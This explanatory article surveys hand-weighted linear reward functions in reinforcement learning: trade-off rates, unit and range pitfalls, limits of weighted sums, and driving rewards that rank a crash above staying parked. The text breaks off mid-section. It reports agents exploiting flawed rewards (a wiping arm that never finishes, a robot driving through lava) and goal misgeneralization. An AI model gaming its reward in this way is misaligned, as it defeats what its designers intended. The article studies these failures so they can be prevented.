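# Hand-weighted reward functions and why they can fail when the environment changes

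## Reward functions, features and weights

A hand-weighted reward function is a formula that scores the behaviour of an artificial agent, such as a robot. It measures several features of the behaviour, multiplies each measurement by a weight that a person has chosen, and adds up the results. Software then searches for behaviour that scores highly. For example, the designer of a cleaning robot might add points for the dirt it removes and subtract points for the time and energy it uses. The weights represent how much each of these matters to the designer. Weights that produce sensible behaviour where the designer tested them can produce bad behaviour in a different environment.

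Reward functions are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical feedback. Other fields use similar functions under different names. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists several: control engineers and motion planners minimise a cost, utility theorists refer to utility, and evolutionary algorithm researchers refer to fitness. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so most warnings about one apply to the other.

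### Agents, policies and total reward

A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of an agent acting in an environment. At each step the environment is in some state. For the cleaning robot, the state covers the robot's position, which patches of floor are dirty and the battery's charge. The agent picks an available action, such as driving forward or starting the brush. The action changes the state, often partly by chance, and the reward function gives that step a number. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that is relevant to what happens next.

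A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each situation. An agent that follows a policy from some starting state produces a run, which the literature calls a trajectory, and the total reward of the run is the sum of the numbers for its steps. Chance makes the same policy score differently on different days, so the standard aim is the expected total, meaning the average over all the runs the policy might produce:

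V(π) = E[ r(step 1) + r(step 2) + r(step 3) + … ]

Here π is the policy, r is the reward and E stands for the average. Many papers also shrink later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. The arguments about weights are the same with or without the discount factor.

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan et al., 2025) points out that the environment fixes the states, the actions and how one state leads to another, while the task designer has to supply the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) calls everything except the reward the "world model". Because the two parts are separate, a designer can keep the reward and change the environment, which is a large part of the appeal of rewards. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) says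 that the field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If that is right, a reward written for one house should also work in another.

### Features, weights and feature totals

Take the cleaning robot and three measured quantities, or features: dirt removed, minutes spent and energy used. On each step the robot's instruments supply a value for each, f1, f2 and f3. The designer chooses three weights, and the reward for the step is

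r = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + w3·f3

with w1 positive, since removing dirt is good, and the other two negative. Researchers call this a linear reward. The simulated walker in Gym-MuJoCo, a standard set of test tasks, has a reward of this general shape. As Yu and colleagues describe it, its makers combined credit for survival, credit for forward movement and a penalty for control effort.

Something useful happens when one adds up a linear reward over a whole run. Every step contributes w1 times the dirt removed on that step. Since w1 never changes, it can come outside the sum, which leaves w1 times all the dirt removed during the run. The same goes for minutes and energy. Averaging over chance does no damage to this, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. So

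V(π) = w1·F1(π) + w2·F2(π) + w3·F3(π)

where F1(π) is the total dirt that policy π removes in an average run, F2(π) the total minutes and F3(π) the total energy. These are the policy's feature totals. Abbeel and Ng, who set out the derivation, call them "feature expectations", and other authors write "feature counts". If later rewards carry a discount, the totals carry the same discount and the equation still holds.

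A policy's value under a linear reward therefore depends only on its feature totals. Two policies with the same three totals get the same score, whether the robot cleans the kitchen first or last, in straight lines or in spirals. Abbeel and Ng note that if an agent flips a coin at the start to choose between two policies, and then follows the chosen one throughout, its feature totals are the average of the two policies' totals. A robot that does a middling job every day can thus tie with one that alternates at random between excellent days and useless ones. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their artificial intelligence textbook, Russell and Norvig discuss nearly the same case. They compare a steady, mediocre cleaner with an energetic one that takes long breaks, and treat the choice between them as a serious philosophical question. A designer who writes a linear reward on total dirt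 settles that question, probably without noticing, by scoring the two cleaners only on their totals.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use the fact that only totals count to fit weights from comparisons between "imagined" runs, each of which is just a list of feature totals. In their pandemic example, the features might be the share of the population in critical condition, the severity of the current rules and hospital capacity. A question then asks whether few critical cases under a long strict lockdown are better or worse than more cases under looser rules. A person or a language model answers, and the procedure looks for weights that agree with the answers. They concede that many of these imagined runs may be physically impossible, but the method still works because weights can rank any list of totals. The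 environment determines which totals a policy can actually reach.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, add that only the direction of the weights matters, not their overall size. Doubling all three of the robot's weights doubles every policy's score, so the ranking stays the same. Choosing three weights therefore means choosing two ratios, each of which sets how much of one feature to give up for a unit of another.

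One objection to linear rewards is that people's preferences are seldom linear. An owner may not care whether cleaning takes ten minutes or fifty, but be furious at seventy. Shi and Knox, drawing on earlier work by Ng and Russell, reply that a designer can build the nonlinearity into a feature. Replacing "minutes" with "minutes beyond the first hour" keeps the sum linear, but the designer has to know about the threshold beforehand. Part of the case for linearity is convenience. Shi and Knox value linear rewards because people can read them, and because their procedure for fitting weights relies on geometry that makes sense only in the linear case. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues likewise assume a linear reward so that their method of choosing questions will work, while allowing that the reward they are trying to match may be non-linear.

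### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

The cleaning robot's reward is extrinsic: it defines a task set from outside. Researchers also give agents intrinsic reward for novelty or learning, such as a bonus for reaching states the agent has seldom visited or for meeting events it predicted badly. Yu and colleagues describe a common way to combine the two, a sum that weights intrinsic reward by λ and extrinsic reward by 1 − λ, where λ is an additional weight that someone has to choose.

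The boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards is less firm than the terms suggest. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) use the terms this way in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, but admit that the distinction is "difficult to make precise". Extrinsic rewards cannot be defined as those that come from outside the agent, because in an animal every reward signal, including the one that follows food, arises inside the body, for instance in the dopamine system.

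In one of their experiments, a simulated agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness, the experimenters' measure of success, rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving a value to every combination of hunger and thirst, and let agents learn under them for 75,000 steps. The best one subtracted 0.05 per step from a hungry agent's reward if it was also thirsty and 0.01 if it was not. Every reward function that beat the best of those based on fitness alone included some penalty for thirst. But if the penalty was so large that it made relief from thirst too attractive, the agent stayed well watered and ate too seldom.

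In another experiment the food was in boxes, and in one version no food appeared until halfway through the agent's life. The best reward function for that version rewarded opening boxes from the start. During the foodless half, opening boxes looked like play, but it prepared the agent for when food appeared. Singh and colleagues present water as an extrinsic reward and an opened box as an intrinsic one, though neither increased fitness by itself. Singh, Lewis and colleagues concluded in a follow-up, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, that "no hard and fast features" separate the two computationally, and that rewarded behaviour can be more or less directly related to success. Dirt, minutes and energy are near the extrinsic end of that range, where the label causes little trouble.

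### What the designer wants and what the designer writes

The thirst experiment involved two functions: the fitness that the experimenters cared about and the reward that the agent learned from. Ordinary engineering involves the same two, but nobody has a formula for the first. The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down, and the proxy reward is the function the designer wrote to stand in for it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from the premise that the true reward is too complex to codify exactly, so the agent optimises an approximation.

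Driving shows why a reward function can be hard to write by hand. Knox and colleagues list relevant attributes that include progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on everyone outside the car. Abbeel and Ng remark that a driver perhaps maximises "personal happiness", which is very hard to compute from the positions and speeds of cars. Although they could drive competently, they did not believe they could confidently write down a reward for driving well.

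A designer can go wrong in choosing features, before setting any weights, because the features are themselves stand-ins for the designer's goals. Shi and Knox start from everyday goals and work towards things a machine can measure. They reduce "avoid traffic" to saving time, which a clock measures directly. For avoiding collisions, they suggest peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), but these can be high both in a crash and in a hard stop that prevents one.

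A designer can deliberately choose a proxy that differs from the true objective. In the work of Singh and colleagues, the learner is limited and does better by the true objective when it learns from a different reward. Designers add shaping reward, which is extra reward that helps an agent learn, for a similar reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider the case in which the designer is limited and makes mistakes. Hand-chosen weights can reflect both the learner's limitations and the designer's, but the failures in new environments that concern Hadfield-Menell and colleagues come from the designer's.

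Papers also disagree about where proxies come from. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* models the proxy as depending on the true reward but, given that reward, not on the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer has a particular environment in mind and tends to pick a proxy that produces good behaviour there. Their assumption seems more realistic for weights set by hand, since Abbeel and Ng report that people often tweak a reward manually until they get the behaviour they want. If a designer chooses weights by watching a robot in one flat, those weights are fitted to that flat, whatever the designer believed they meant.

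### Planning afresh and running an old policy

Suppose the robot moves from the test flat to a large house. Its software might plan afresh by mapping the house and computing the best policy for it under the same reward function. Alternatively, the robot might keep running the policy it learned in the flat, without using the reward function again. It may behave badly in either case, but for different reasons.

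Russell and Norvig's chapter *Intelligent Agents* gives an example of the second situation from nature. A dung beetle fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away, the beetle carries on and makes the same plugging movements without it. The chapter also describes a vacuum cleaner with two squares to clean, which sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one. This rule is as good as any when each clean square earns a point per step, moving carries no penalty and clean squares stay clean. If each move loses a point, the rule becomes wasteful, because the machine keeps moving back and forth over a clean floor. It would then do better to stop once both squares are clean, or to check them occasionally if dirt can return. Unlike a fixed rule, a planner that knows the reward and the facts about dirt can work out the better policy in each case.

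Trained agents can fail as the beetle does while appearing much more capable. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained to reach a coin that was always in the same place. When the coin is moved, the agent may still avoid obstacles skilfully but travel to the wrong position. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes this from incompetence in new conditions, such as blundering into the obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) stresses that such misgeneralization can happen even when the designer's specification is correct. A reward for getting the coin specifies the goal correctly, and an agent that used it to make a new plan would go to the coin's new position.

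The main example in *Inverse Reward Design*| runs the other way.

A designer called Alice writes a reward for a mobile robot that favours reaching a target quickly and driving on dirt paths rather than grass. It works when she tests it on ground with only dirt and grass. The robot then encounters lava, which the reward does not penalise. It plans the best new route under the reward as written, and drives through the lava. The fault is in the reward, not in behaviour carried over from testing, so a better planner would not help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* similarly argues that if the reward used in planning is biased, a more accurate model of the world can make the agent more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

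This suggests a way to tell the two faults apart by keeping the written reward and planning again in the new environment. If the behaviour is now good, the old policy was at fault. If it is still bad and the planning was sound, the reward is at fault. Exact replanning may be impossible for a large trained system, so the test is sometimes only a thought experiment, but it still helps show whether to repair the policy or the reward.

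Alice left something out, but a reward can also fail without such an omission. Suppose the cleaning robot moves from the flat to a house with more rooms, thicker carpets and dirt in different places, but no lava or anything else the designer failed to foresee. The robot measures dirt, minutes and energy correctly and makes a new plan without error. Its owner wants the same things as before, and the weights are the ones that worked in the flat. Why can a reward that worked in testing fail when only the surroundings have changed?

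## What a set of weights tells the agent to trade

What the agent trades depends partly on the reward's trade-off rates, which are the ratios between its weights. Decision analysts, who help organisations choose between options when their aims conflict, use similar rates. In *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, Keeney (2002) defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective that makes up for a loss on another, and identifies 12 mistakes people often make in setting one.

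### Three cleaning modes on a hard floor

Suppose the cleaning robot has three modes, which give the results below on the hard floor of the test flat. Energy is in watt-hours. The designer gives a weight of 1 to each percentage point of dirt removed, −0.5 to each minute and −0.3 to each watt-hour.

| Mode | Dirt removed (%) | Minutes | Watt-hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 70 | 10 | 10 | 70 − 5 − 3 = 62 |
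| Standard | 90 | 20 | 20 | 90 − 10 − 6 = 74 |
| Deep | 98 | 40 | 50 | 98 − 20 − 15 = 63 |

Standard scores highest. At these weights, removing one point of dirt is worth two minutes, or about 3.3 watt-hours. Going from Quick to Standard removes 20 more points of dirt, while the extra 10 minutes and 10 watt-hours add a penalty of 8 points. Going from Standard to Deep removes only 8 more points of dirt, while the extra 20 minutes and 30 watt-hours add a penalty of 19.

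The designer may never have formed an opinion on whether a minute is worth half a percentage point of dirt, but a weight of −0.5 still commits the robot to that rate.

The weighted sum also commits the robot to the same rate everywhere. The robot will spend two minutes to go from 60% to 61%, and two minutes to go from 97% to 98%, however much energy it has already used. According to the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, a weighted sum is valid only if the trade-off between any two criteria does not depend on the level of a third. If an owner would wait ten more minutes for a cleaner floor when the battery is full, but not when it is nearly flat, the owner's preferences break that condition. In practice, the guide's warning sign is the answer "it depends" to a question about preferences.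 The guide recommends reconsidering the choice of criteria, which is usually simpler than replacing the weighted sum with another formula.

### All the weights that pick Standard

How much does the robot's good behaviour reveal about the weights? Since only ratios matter, the dirt weight can stay at 1. Let the robot lose a points per minute and b points per watt-hour, with neither penalty below zero. Standard beats Quick when

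90 − 20a − 20b > 70 − 10a − 10b, which simplifies to a + b < 2

and it beats Deep when

90 − 20a − 20b > 98 − 40a − 50b, which simplifies to 20a + 30b > 8.

The robot chooses Standard for any pair of penalties that meets both conditions. On a graph with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis, the pairs that meet the first condition form a triangle with corners at the origin, a = 2 and b = 2. Outside the triangle, the penalties are so heavy that the robot chooses Quick. The second condition removes a small piece at the origin, where the penalties are so light that the robot chooses Deep, and leaves about 97% of the triangle.

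The designer's pair, a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, is well within these limits, with a + b = 0.8 and 20a + 30b = 19. The pair a = 0.3 and b = 0.2 is too, with sums of 0.5 and 12 and mode scores of 65, 80 and 76. Even if the designer ignored energy entirely, with a = 1 and b = 0, the scores would be 60, 70 and 58, and the robot would still pick Standard.

More than one set of weights can therefore produce good behaviour in the test flat. The first pair makes a point of dirt worth two minutes, and the second more than three. This difference has no effect on the hard floor because the three modes differ so much there, but it may affect behaviour on carpet, where the same modes take different amounts of time and energy.

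Shi and Knox use the same geometry to fit weights deliberately. Each answer about which of two outcomes is better divides the space of possible weights along a flat boundary and rules out the weights on one side. Their procedure chooses each question to cut the remaining region roughly in half. For the cleaning robot, a useful question would compare Standard with an imagined run that removes 92% of the dirt in 25 minutes for the same 20 watt-hours. The imagined run gains 2 points of dirt and loses 5a. It scores half a point below Standard with a = 0.5 and half a point above with a = 0.3, so a single answer separates the two pairs. The designer could not have learned this by watching the robot, because none of its modes gives that result. Even after many questions, the procedure leaves a small region of weights that are all consistent with every answer.

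### Why a large weight can have little influence

The size of a weight depends on the units of its feature. A penalty of 0.5 per minute is the same as 30 per hour, and 0.3 per watt-hour is the same as 300 per kilowatt-hour. A designer who compares only the numbers might conclude that energy dominates one version of the reward and hardly matters in another, even though both versions rank all policies the same way.

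A mistake over units can change the robot's choice. Suppose the designer intends penalties of 0.3 per minute and 0.2 per watt-hour, but the software reports time in hours, so the time penalty almost vanishes. Standard scores 85.9 and Deep 87.8, so the robot chooses Deep and spends forty minutes on every clean. With the other pair, 0.5 and 0.3, the same mistake would go unnoticed on this floor because Standard still beats Deep by about one point.

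A feature's influence on the score also depends on how much it varies between the available options. On the hard floor, dirt varies by 28 points, time by 30 minutes and energy by 40 watt-hours. Multiplying each range by its weight gives the most that feature can change the score, which is 28 for dirt, 15 for time and 12 for energy. If all three modes took between 20 and 21 minutes, time could change the score by no more than 5, even with a time penalty ten times as large.

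This is why the Government Analysis Function rejects weights based only on the names of the criteria. People may give safety a very high weight because it sounds important, even if the options hardly differ in safety. The guide recommends swing weighting, in which people judge how much the change from the worst level to the best matters on each criterion. For the robot, they would judge whether going from removing 70% of the dirt to removing 98% matters more than cutting the time from 40 minutes to 10.

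The distinction matters most when someone rescales the features. Many scoring methods turn each feature into a number from 0, for the worst option present, to 10, for the best. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, shows how this can go wrong, using the example of a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The buyer is comparing three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Rescaling stretches that trivial difference over the full range, and the cheapest car wins with 7 points against about 4 for the next cheapest, although it is no better than either rival on anything except price. The weight on price should fall to about 0.18 to reflect the narrow range. In Monat's partly corrected version it falls only to 0.51, and the cheapest car would still win, by about 5.1 to 4.9.

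People rarely make the full correction. Monat collects experiments that score the adjustment from 0 (none) to 1 (the right amount). In the two that report an average, it was 0.34. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared three ways of asking for weights. Direct ratings of importance did not adjust for the range, but swing weights and explicit trade-off questions did, though by less than they should have. Monat concludes that people think of importance as fixed, and recommends scales whose end points do not depend on the options being compared.

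Most rewards for robots use physical units, which already have this advantage because a penalty of half a point per minute means the same whether the modes differ by one minute or thirty. The advantage disappears if the designer rescales minutes to run from 0 to 1 over the range seen in testing. On the hard floor, where that range is 30 minutes, the rescaled time penalty would be 15 points. If someone later rescaled time over a two-minute range and kept the penalty at 15, each minute would subtract 7.5 points instead of 0.5.

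When an agent learns by trial and error, instead of choosing among finished options as the robot did, a feature can guide its learning only if the feature varies among the things the agent tries. Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026), in *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, describe training a model to transcribe document pages with a reward of 34 terms, 12 of them penalties for particular errors. The training method compares several attempts at the same page. If every attempt gets the same score for, say, table structure, that term cannot favour one attempt over another, whatever its weight. They found that fixed weights alone could let one aspect of quality dominate the rest, so they adjust the weights according to how much each term varies. They don't give every term the same variation, because that could make the penalties as influential as the qualities they are meant to protect.

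*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) addresses a similar problem in robots, whose reward terms often differ greatly in magnitude. Standardising each term separately would erase the ratios between them, so the method applies one common scale to all the terms to preserve those ratios. *GDPO* (2026), which proposes another way of training on several rewards at once, reports that a model often concentrates on an objective that is much easier than the others, regardless of the weights. The designer then has to exaggerate the difference in weights to offset the difference in difficulty, so the weights no longer describe the trade-offs the designer would accept.

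### What no weighting can do

A weighted sum cannot produce every sensible behaviour, however patiently a designer adjusts the weights. Two features, dirt removed and time taken, are enough to show this, so we can leave energy out. Suppose the robot can remove 70% of the dirt in 10 minutes, 76% in 20 minutes, or 98% in 40 minutes. No option beats another on both features, because each one that removes more dirt also takes longer. An owner could reasonably want the middle one.

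With a penalty of a per minute, the middle option beats the first when 76 − 20a > 70 − 10a, so a must be below 0.6. It beats the last when 76 − 20a > 98 − 40a, so a must be above 1.1. No value of a meets both conditions, so a designer can't get the robot to choose the middle option by adjusting the penalty. As the penalty rises, the robot switches directly from the 40-minute clean to the 10-minute clean at about a = 0.93, where those two tie at 60.7 and the middle option scores 57.3.

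*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a way to picture this. Under a weighted sum, each policy's score is a linear function of the weights, so plotting the scores of the three options against a gives three falling straight lines. At any value of a, the robot follows the option whose line is highest, and the middle option's line is never the highest.

In multi-objective optimisation, the field that studies such problems, using a weighted sum is called linear scalarisation. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other available policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. These policies form the Pareto front, which includes all three of the robot's options. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) uses the term "convex hull" for the policies that are best under some set of linear weights, which here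 are only the first and last options.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) state the general result in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*. If every weight is positive (with time counted as minutes saved), the policy with the best weighted sum is always Pareto optimal, because a policy that was at least as good on everything and better on something would have a larger sum. Conversely, every Pareto-optimal policy is best under some set of positive weights if the agent may act at random, but if it may not, some Pareto-optimal policies, such as the 20-minute clean, are not best under any weights.

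Randomness changes the result because it adds new options. Suppose the robot chooses at random each day, doing the 10-minute clean with probability 2/3 and the 40-minute clean with probability 1/3. On average, it removes 79.3% of the dirt in 20 minutes. The steady 20-minute clean removes only 76%, so if only averages matter, it is no longer Pareto optimal and a weighted sum correctly excludes it. But the length of each clean may matter too. An owner who is out for 25 minutes a day wants the robot to finish in 20 minutes every time, and the random mix sometimes takes 40. A limit on the length of each clean would express that preference directly.

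The weights also give the designer little control over the mixture. At a = 0.93, the two-to-one mixture ties for the best score with both pure options and every other mixture of them. If a is slightly higher or lower, one of the pure options scores best. Qiu and colleagues make the same point with two actions worth (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) on two objectives. Equal weights leave every mixture of the two tied, so a designer cannot use the weights to select a particular mixture.

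Engineers have known about these problems for decades. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) examined them when weighted sums were already a standard way to trace a Pareto front. In more recent learning experiments, *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested several methods on a version of Deep-Sea Treasure, a benchmark in which a submarine must trade the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. The linear method had trouble with solutions in the inward-curving part of the front, where the robot's middle option also lies, and it lost some solutions it had found earlier in training. A method that keeps track of the whole front found most of them. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats the limitation as well established.

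Qiu and colleagues favour an alternative called Tchebycheff scalarisation. It measures how far each option falls short of the best available level on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. For the robot, the best levels are 98% of the dirt and 10 minutes. With both weights at 1, the largest shortfall is 28 for the 10-minute clean (in dirt), 30 for the 40-minute clean (in minutes) and 22 for the 20-minute clean, so the 20-minute clean wins. The method still needs weights, and the units matter as much as before. It is also harder to optimise directly, and because it compares totals for whole runs, a designer generally cannot write it as a reward that adds up step by step. In the Deep-Sea Treasure experiment, it did much better than the weighted sum but still missed part of the front.

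### A wiping robot that earned more by not finishing

In the cleaning example, every extra minute lowers the robot's reward, so it has a reason to stop. *Learning a High-quality Robotic Wiping Policy Using Systematic Reward Analysis* (Liu, Kang and Ha, 2025) describes a task in which the reward gave the robot a reason to keep going. A simulated robot arm had to wipe its way across a table to two marked spots while pressing with a steady force of 60 newtons, on surfaces that varied in curvature and friction. Under the first version of the reward, the arm earned points at every step for good contact and the right force, earned a bonus for wiping the marked spots, and lost points for abrupt movements and collisions.

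To analyse the reward, Liu and colleagues reduced it to two numbers: the most the arm can earn for quality in one step (Q) and the bonus for completing the task (C). They then compared three strategies. A careful arm wipes well and finishes, a hasty arm rushes to the end with poor contact, and a third arm keeps wiping well but never finishes. The designer wants the careful strategy to score best by a wide margin.

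Consider the endless strategy first. Their figures correspond to a discount factor of 0.99, which makes a reward count for 1% less with each step of delay. By finishing, the careful arm gives up Q on every later step, and at the moment of finishing that lost income is worth

0.99Q + 0.99²Q + 0.99³Q + … = 99Q.

So C must be well above 99Q. But C also has an upper limit, because the discount makes a bonus worth more when it comes sooner, and if C is too large the arm earns more by rushing. Liu and colleagues considered the case in which the hasty arm finishes after one step and the careful arm needs all 200. For the careful arm to earn more, C must be well below a limit between 99.02Q and 101.30Q, depending on how badly the hasty arm wipes. C cannot be both well above 99Q and well below even the highest of these limits, so they conclude that the original form of the reward is infeasible.

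That conclusion holds for a bonus that has to work in the worst case. If the hasty arm took 20 steps at half the quality and the careful arm took 25, the same formula would put the upper limit at about 336Q, high enough to leave a wide range of workable bonuses. A designer who knew the surface and how fast the arm could finish might find one. Liu and colleagues wanted one policy for many surfaces, so they could not count on knowing either.

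They fixed this by changing what the reward measured. They drew concentric rings around each marked point and rewarded contact and force only once per ring. After the arm has crossed all the rings, further wiping adds no reward, and the penalty for abrupt movement still applies. Because wiping endlessly no longer increases the reward, the lower limit on C falls below zero, and any positive bonus well under 99Q makes careful wiping the best strategy.

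In simulation, the arm completed the task in 92% of attempts, up from 58%, and the average number of steps fell from 38 to 29. Under the original reward, four of five training runs settled on poor strategies, with endless wiping in half the cases. No run under the new reward ended in endless wiping, and Liu and colleagues credit this for the rise in completion. But force control got worse, with the error measure rising from 267 to 333. The error fell to 243 only when a language model also adjusted the weights during training, which raised completion to 98%.

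The comparison also somewhat favored the new reward. Both versions started with a bonus of 1,000 and a maximum quality reward of 29, so C was about 34 times Q, far below the 99 that the original form needs to make finishing worthwhile. Endless wiping was therefore the better strategy under the baseline's weights, and the experiment does not show how a better-chosen bonus would have fared. It does show how easily a reasonable choice can go wrong, since Liu and colleagues had set the bonus to match the total quality reward over the expected length of a run, which sounds like a fair balance between the two aims.

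How well the new reward worked still depended on its weights. In further runs, Liu and colleagues set the bonus at only a tenth of the quality reward. Careful wiping still scored highest, but after 600,000 training steps the arm almost never completed the task. The inequalities determine which behaviour scores best, but an agent has to come across that behaviour before it can learn to prefer it.

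## How designers choose weights in practice

Liu and colleagues had a rule for setting their bonus, although it didn't work as they had hoped. Most designers instead use trial and error. They write a weighted sum, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, adjust the weights and train again. If a cleaning robot leaves dirt in the corners, the designer raises the weight on dirt. If the robot then spends an hour on one room, the designer raises the penalty on time. The designer stops when the robot's behaviour is satisfactory.

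In a survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Knox and colleagues found the same practice in autonomous driving when they reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars. They studied ten of the papers closely, asking their authors for missing details. The eight author teams that explained how they arrived at their rewards had all started with a linear reward and changed its weights or features by hand until the agent drove well enough.

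Trial and error is useful because a designer who has no idea what a minute is worth can still recognise a bad clean. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers, such as a car that circles forever to collect reward for progress. They think trial and error may be the reason, since a designer would notice the circling and retune. But designers can correct only the problems that appear in testing, and those depend on the agent as well as the reward. Designers probably also train the final agent for longer than the ones they watched while tuning, so the weights may not suit even that agent.

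### Rewards that score a crash above staying parked

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for a reward function. Failing any of the top four in this table reveals a flaw in the reward, while failing any of the others is a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Finding or example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 papers, for example for staying in the middle of the lane |
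| Preference order | Two runs that people and the reward rank differently | 7 of 9 rewards score a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | A crash rate that people would reject but that still scores well | All 9 rewards |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns extra reward | A racing car that kept to the centre of the track when another line was faster |
| Missing features | An outcome that matters but has no effect on the reward | A rough ride, if the reward counts only progress |
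| Redundant features | Two features that count the same outcome | Penalties for collisions and for repairs both count damage to the car |
| Trial and error | Retuning the reward to help an agent perform | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | No account of the reward, discount, time step or end of a run | 9 of the 10 papers studied closely |

To check the preference order, they compared a car that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten rewards they studied closely allowed the comparison. The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how the crash can win:

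r = 1 × (metres of progress) + 0.05 × (gain in speed, km/h) − 0.00002 × (new collision damage, from 0 to 1) − 2 × (new overlap with the pavement) − 2 × (new overlap with the other lane)

On a one-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and wrecks itself in the other lane after 500 metres scores about 501: 500 for distance, plus 3 for speed, minus 0.00002 for damage and 2 for being in the other lane. The penalty for wrecking the car cancels out only a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. The crash also ends the drive, so the car loses the points for the remaining 500 metres, but a car that was certain to crash halfway would still score more by setting off than by staying parked, which scores 0.

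Seven of the nine rewards ranked the crash first. Knox and colleagues say one of the seven, written for a racing video game, should not be judged by the standards of real roads. They also left discounting out of their comparison, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Including it would not correct the CARLA reward's ranking, because the crash comes at the end of the drive, where discounting shrinks its penalty most.

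### How often a car can crash and still outscore a parked one

The other two rewards scored the parked car higher than the certain crash, so Knox and colleagues asked how likely a crash has to be before parking scores better. One of these rewards was for crossing an intersection. The car loses 0.01 every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 if it crashes and gains 1 if it gets across. They assume that a crossing takes four seconds and covers 20 metres. A successful crossing then scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second time limit scores −1.

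Let p be the share of attempts that succeed. Driving and waiting tie when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1, which gives p = 9.1 / 10.9 ≈ 0.835.

At the indifference point, driving and waiting score the same. Each success gains 1.8 points over waiting and each crash loses 9.1, so about five successes make up for one crash. Five crossings and a crash halfway through the sixth cover about 110 metres. A car that crashes less often than once every 110 metres therefore scores better by driving than by waiting.

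The other reward, for driving through crowds, is stricter because its collision penalty grows with the square of the car's speed. Waiting scores −120, a successful 40-metre drive scores −31, and a crash scores about −2,342. (The appendix prints −515.71 for the crash, but the formula gives the larger penalty, and the appendix's final result matches it.) Here p is 0.962, or about one crash per kilometre.

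For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. Under the stricter reward, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as this teenager and still score as well as a parked car. None of the nine rewards requires a car to drive more safely than the teenager. The comparison is rough, since a kilometre of intersections or crowds is more dangerous than a kilometre of ordinary road, but that is unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000. To require at most one crash per 2,000 kilometres, the intersection reward would need a crash penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10, so that one crash outweighed 100,000 successful crossings.

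Competent engineers might choose a crash penalty of 10 because a car that is just learning to drive crashes constantly. If the penalty is very large, the car may learn, correctly, that it should not drive yet, and then never move enough to improve. A designer who sees a stationary car will be tempted to lower the penalty. The weight then reflects how badly the car drove during tuning as well as how bad a crash is. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

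They also suggest setting weights without watching the agent, by expressing every feature in money. Fuel already has a price, and government agencies routinely put one on small changes in the risk of death. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. Other features are harder to price. Breaking the law can lead to fines, lost time or prison, and a passenger's fear when the car brakes late has no market price. Still, a designer can use evidence from outside the test track to defend a price, but not to defend a bare weight such as 0.00002.

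### The same rewards with different learning algorithms

The driving review covers finished rewards, while Booth and colleagues studied the tuning process. They used a version of Singh and colleagues' hunger-and-thirst grid, in which a thirsty agent cannot eat. In this version, each run lasts 200 steps, the agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. The true objective is still the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

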